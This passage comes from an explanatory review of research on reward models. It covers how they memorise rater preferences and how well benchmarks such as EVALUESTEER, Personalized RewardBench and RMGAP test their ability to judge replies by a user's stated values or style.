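Verhoeven and colleagues found that reward models memorised easy pairs and learned general rules for difficult or controversial ones, the reverse of what they expected from a good reward model. When a rater strongly preferred one reply, training on the pair made the models much more confident about it, but they were hardly better at predicting such pairs when held out. For PRISM, this is partly by design, because the training objective included the size of each rater's preference. The pattern also appeared in Community Alignment, where the models were trained only on which reply won.

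The models also predicted preferences for compliant replies well on unseen pairs, but had to memorise the cases where raters preferred a refusal. On new prompts they would therefore tend to favour compliant replies, as language-model judges did, even though people disagree about refusals.

The clearest link between memorisation and raters appeared in Community Alignment, where memorisation was unusually high for people with at most a secondary education. This was mainly because the models predicted these raters' choices poorly when those pairs were held out. These raters did not differ from the others in their English or their choice of topics, but almost all of them had joined in a second wave of recruitment, which aimed to include more people with less education. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the models memorised this trait through the raters' prompts and preferences.

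The models may instead have memorised individual raters. With random subsets, holding out one person would have left most of their group in the training data. If the models had learned the group's shared preferences, those other members' ratings should have helped them predict the held-out person's choices. Verhoeven and colleagues also stress that their findings are associations and that five held-out models per pair give noisy estimates.

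They then used the autoencoder method of Movva and colleagues to see which kinds of pair were hard for the models. In PRISM, replies that took a side on controversial political subjects tended to get middling probabilities, whether the pairs were used in training or held out. This could mean that the scores themselves reflect some disagreement about politics. But these probabilities are averages over many models, so an average of 50% could come from 20 models that all give probabilities near 50%, or from ten that give one reply a high probability and ten that give it a low one.

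## Whether reward models can judge by values stated in the prompt

A reward model that prefers secular replies by default might still score a religious reply higher when the prompt describes a devout user. If reward models can adjust in this way, developers could serve people with different values without recovering each rater's reward function. Ryan and colleagues had to infer personas from past choices, but here the prompt states what the user values or wants.

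Three recent benchmarks test parts of this ability. The best models do clearly better than chance, and they are nearly perfect when the prompt contains only the relevant value. They do much worse when that value is buried in a long profile.

### One question, two users

In one item from *EVALUESTEER*, a benchmark by Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025), the user asks "Should I believe in God?" Reply A calls belief a personal decision and describes other sources of meaning, such as friendships, hobbies and humanism. Reply B presents faith as a source of purpose, comfort and moral guidance. The prompt also lists well over a hundred statements about the user, including "God is not important in my life", and the correct choice is A.

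A model with a secular default gets this item right without reading the profile. The informative test is whether it switches to B for a user who considers God important. Write $\Delta$ for A's score minus B's, and split it into a default lean $d$ and a response to the profile $t$:

$$\Delta_{\text{secular user}} = d + t, \qquad \Delta_{\text{religious user}} = d - t$$

The model chooses correctly for both users only if $t$ is larger than the size of $d$. Suppose the gap is 2.0 for the secular user and 0.6 for the religious one. Then $d = 1.3$ and $t = 0.7$. The profile moves the scores in the right direction, but the model still picks A for both users, so its accuracy is 50%, the same as if it had ignored the profile. A model can therefore respond to stated values too weakly for the response to show up in its accuracy.

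### Finding the relevant value in a long profile

Ghate and colleagues took their value profiles from the World Values Survey, which questioned about 94,000 people in its latest wave on religion, family, politics and trust. Ten of its questions place each person on two axes, one from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with economic and physical security to concern with self-expression. The team chose 18 respondents with different combinations of values and paired each with 16 combinations of style preferences (long or short, hard or easy to read, confident or tentative, warm or cold), producing 288 users.

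GPT-4o then wrote two replies with opposing stances for each of 24 prompts and rewrote them in the different styles. In two-thirds of the resulting 165,888 comparisons, the replies differ in values and sometimes also in style, while in the rest they differ only in style. Random guessing would score 50%.

The team tested two Skywork reward models that output scores and four language models used as judges. With the full profile of around 200 value statements, the best accuracy was just under 75%. A model would score 75% if it applied the profile correctly to half the pairs and guessed on the rest. With only the relevant statements, accuracy was above 99%, partly because the team kept only conversations on which GPT-4.1 chose perfectly under those conditions. Still, this result shows that the items are solvable, so much of the shortfall with the full profile must come from difficulty picking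 out the relevant statements.

Reasoning before answering helped some judges. On pairs that varied in confidence, GPT-4.1 Mini's accuracy rose from 67.3% to 73.5% when it was told to put values first and reasoned step by step. In one case about religion, it had chosen a faith-affirming reply for a secular user, but corrected this after identifying the statement about God in its reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Flash didn't improve, but its output had a length limit.

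When given no profile, all six models tended to favour secular replies and replies with less national pride and less respect for authority. They differed on abortion, homosexuality and whether most people can be trusted. Most preferred long, cold and difficult prose, although Gemini preferred short replies. The test can't show whether these defaults come from raters or from pretraining, but Christian and colleagues found that some leanings of this kind come from the base model.

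### When style and values conflict

In some pairs, one reply fits only the user's values and the other fits only their preferred style. When the prompt didn't state which mattered more, the models chose the reply with the right style more often, by an average of 33 percentage points (roughly 66% to 34%). The gap was widest for the Qwen-based Skywork model, at 47 points.

The reward models still favored style over values when Ghate and colleagues cut the profile to four statements of each kind. The larger number of value statements in the full profiles, which might have diluted each one, therefore can't explain the result. A default preference for long replies can't explain it either, because half the users want short ones.

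The models' default values might explain part of their apparent preference for style. Whenever a model ignores the profile and picks the secular reply for a traditional user, the choice counts as a preference for style. Ghate and colleagues expected about 50% accuracy without a profile, but they report that the model that was most accurate with a profile scored 42% without one. That could happen if the models' defaults conflicted with most of the 18 value profiles, in which case the preference for style is smaller than it looks.

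Choosing style over values also isn't clearly a mistake. Someone who wants a short answer may prefer a short reply they mildly disagree with to a long one they endorse. The result is more worrying for a user who cares about the subject, because the right tone may make a mismatch in values harder to notice.

### Replies written for one person

In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested whether reward models can recognise what a particular person wants from an answer. They used 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle and society, each from a different user. Each question came with the user's earlier posts and a list of points the user wanted the answer to cover. Gemini 3 Flash wrote two replies to each question, one that covered those points and one that avoided them.

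Human annotators gave the chosen replies about 4.9 out of 5 on the user's points and the rejected replies about 1.5. Both kinds scored above 4 on factuality, relevance and helpfulness, but the rejected replies averaged 0.3 to 0.7 lower, so the pairs are similar but not equal in general quality.

In one example, a student who is bored with a PhD asks whether to tell their supervisor. The chosen reply recommends an open conversation and suggests proposing a change of direction. The rejected reply recommends moving the research towards computing but never answers the question about the supervisor. A reader who knew nothing about the student could easily prefer the chosen reply.

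This helps explain the main result, which Ma and colleagues obtained without giving the models any user profile. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, at 72% to 76% depending on the subject, compared with 50% for guessing. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that these scores mostly measure how much individual users' wishes overlap with general ideas of a good answer.

Style may also have revealed some of the chosen replies. A simple classifier trained on the benchmark's pairs identified the chosen reply 61% to 65% of the time from the frequencies of words such as "the" and "of". However, paraphrasing every reply changed the accuracy of six reward models by at most about two points, so the models probably relied mainly on content.

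The experiments with profiles test more directly whether models can judge by a stated standard. Adding the user's raw posts to the prompt lowered average accuracy. Ma and colleagues then trained a separate model to turn the posts into a list of points the user would probably want covered. With this list, reward models recovered the lost accuracy and often did better than they had without a profile. Gemini 3 Flash scored 98% to 99% when given the user's actual list, but it had also written the replies from those lists. An unrelated judge would probably score lower on replies written by people.

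As with the survey profiles, a clear standard was easy to apply but hard to extract from a large amount of personal information. *Steerable Pluralism* also makes the standard explicit, by having a language model compare replies on fine-grained attributes and choose based on the user's preferences for those attributes.

### Whether benchmark scores predict better assistants

Ma and colleagues checked whether reward models that score higher on their benchmark lead to better personalised replies. They used six reward models to pick the best of 16 replies from a small language model and, separately, to train that model with PPO. Another language model graded the results against each user's list.

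The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and the quality of the replies was 0.26 for picking and 0.37 for PPO, compared with 0.03 to 0.14 for two older personalised benchmarks. But with only six models, a random ordering would reach 0.26 about a third of the time and 0.37 about a quarter of the time. The benchmark correctly identified the reward model that led to the best replies, the 7-billion-parameter InternLM2, but it ranked the 1.8-billion-parameter InternLM2 last when that model came second in both downstream tests.

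Ma and colleagues report narrow confidence intervals for each model's accuracy, but the correlation is still uncertain because it is based on six models. *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (2025) found a similarly weak link when reward models guide an assistant's choice of words as it writes, with rank correlations between 0.08 and 0.31 for reward-model accuracy and success at this task. A reward model that follows stated preferences on a benchmark may therefore do little to help an assistant follow them.

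### Four replies, each right for a different request

In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) built a benchmark on which a default preference for some styles can't raise a model's score. Each of its 1,097 items has four replies in different styles and four requests, and each reply is the right answer to one of the requests. In one item, all four replies explain armed robbery. A terse, formal definition suits someone preparing legal documents, while a long, casual explanation suits someone running a safety workshop for teenagers. A model that always ranked the replies in the same order would choose correctly in exactly 50% of pairs and pick the best of all four 25% of the time.

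Zhou and Li also paraphrased each request twice and measured how often a model gave the same complete ranking for all three versions. They tested 24 combinations of model and scoring method, some of which are shown in the table.

| Model and method | Best of two | Best of four | Same ranking for all three versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 8 billion parameters, outputs a score | 70.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |
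| Qwen3, 235 billion, ranks all four replies | 69.8% | 49.3% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, ranks all four replies | 67.8% | 46.8% | 10.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion, probability that a reply is good | 66.8% | 43.8% | 34.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, grades each reply from 1 to 10 | 52.5% | 29.2% | 42.3% |
| Guessing | 50% | 25% | 0.2% |

The best results are roughly what a model would get by matching the style to the request in a third of cases and guessing in the rest. Some judges that grade replies from 1 to 10 scored below 50%. The benchmark counts ties as errors, and these judges probably scored so low because they often gave two replies the same grade.

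A model that ignored the request would score 100% in the last column, because it would give the same ranking every time. Two language models trained with DPO were consistent in 56% and 59% of cases, about as often as the best Skywork model, but they chose the better of two replies only about 55% of the time. Zhou and Li shuffled the replies before asking judges to rank them, so inconsistent rankings may be due to the order as well as the wording.

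RMGAP measures sensitivity to style rather than values. It excludes refusals, and its safety prompts only sound dangerous, so it leaves out the disputes over compliance that divide raters. Current reward models still score low on it, which suggests they will struggle to apply a user's values when a request only implies them, since that should be harder than inferring that a safety workshop for teenagers needs casual language.

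### Reward models that output scores and language-model judges

On RMGAP, the small Skywork model was as accurate as a judge with about thirty times as many parameters, and much steadier. On Personalized RewardBench, the 7-billion-parameter InternLM2 beat GPT-5.1 in all three subjects and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in two. But none of these models had the user's profile, so InternLM2's advantage was in predicting what people generally like.

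Judges seem better than ordinary reward models at applying a value stated in the prompt. In tests by Ghate and colleagues, information about the user's values helped judges more than information about style, while the two Skywork models did better with style. A judge can search the user's profile step by step before choosing, whereas an ordinary reward model computes its score in one pass. Elle found that steering alone was not enough to overcome reward models' poor alignment with several demographic groups.

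The newest models in these three benchmarks are Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, so the results may understate what judges can do in late 2026. Stronger language models should be better at finding one relevant statement among 200, because that is a reading task. The weakness of small reward models may last longer, because developers usually train them on prompts without profiles.

### Following a stated value and storing raters' values

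Suppose a developer trains a reward model only on secular raters. If its base model could already connect "God is important in my life" with the faith-affirming reply, the reward model might still choose that reply for a religious user. Success on such an item therefore shows that the model can use its context, but not that the training preserved anybody's values.

Qwen2.5, which had no special training as a reward model, chose the better of two replies on the RMGAP benchmark more often than Tulu's 8-billion-parameter reward model did (66.8% against 62.7%). A model can therefore match a reply to a stated need without learning from raters' comparisons.

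Standard preference data also give a reward model little chance to learn which people hold which values, because the data don't describe the raters. To test whether a model learns this anyway, researchers could train two copies, one with a group's ratings and one without, and then name the group in the prompt without listing its values. If the first copy predicted the choices of new people from that group better than the second, and its advantage shrank when the prompt named a different group, the model would have learned something specific about the group from those ratings.

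A model's failure to judge by stated values is just as hard to interpret. The model may miss the relevant statement, treat the profile as part of the question, or identify the user's values but not the reply that fits them. In each case, it could still have learned something about the values of the people who rated its training data. Giving the model a single relevant statement rules out the first problem, and also testing it with the opposite statement shows whether its default preference is too strong for a statement to change.

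A developer who only wants to serve users well may not need to know where the ability comes from. But the ability helps only users who have stated their values, because the model uses its default for everyone else.

### Profiles and replies written by language models

Synthetic data let researchers vary one thing at a time, but they can exaggerate differences between people. GPT-4o wrote replies on opposite sides of each survey statement, and Gemini 3 Flash was instructed to avoid what the user wanted. Ordinary replies are seldom so far apart, so models may be less accurate at picking the one that fits a real user.

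The same methods can also oversimplify differences between people. One survey respondent whose answers Ghate and colleagues used would not want homosexual neighbours but agrees that homosexual couples are as good parents as other couples. The benchmark bases the correct answer to each question on a single relevant statement, so it doesn't test how such a person would weigh conflicting convictions. The team also combined every set of values with every set of styles, although people's values may influence the tone they want.

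Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) found in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* that language models often alter other attributes of a text when asked to change one. In the data of Ghate and colleagues, the long versions of replies average 28 words per sentence and the short ones 13, so they differ in reading difficulty as well as length. Making a reply warmer might also soften its stance, which could help explain why accuracy was about three points lower on pairs that varied in warmth.

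The number of comparisons can also make the results look more precise than they are. All 165,888 come from 24 conversations, so one unusual pair of replies about God or immigration affects thousands of results. Fixing this would take more questions rather than more users or styles.

Three annotators working with Ghate and colleagues checked 200 of the replies and found nearly all of them acceptable. They judged whether each reply expressed the intended value and style, not whether a person with the profile would choose it. A person who doesn't consider God important might still want a sympathetic account of faith when asking whether to believe. Researchers could test the answer key by having people fill in the survey and then choose between the replies. Collecting many choices per pair, as Jiang and colleagues did with their 25 ratings, would also show how often people with similar profiles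 disagree. That disagreement limits how accurate any model that sees only the profile could be.
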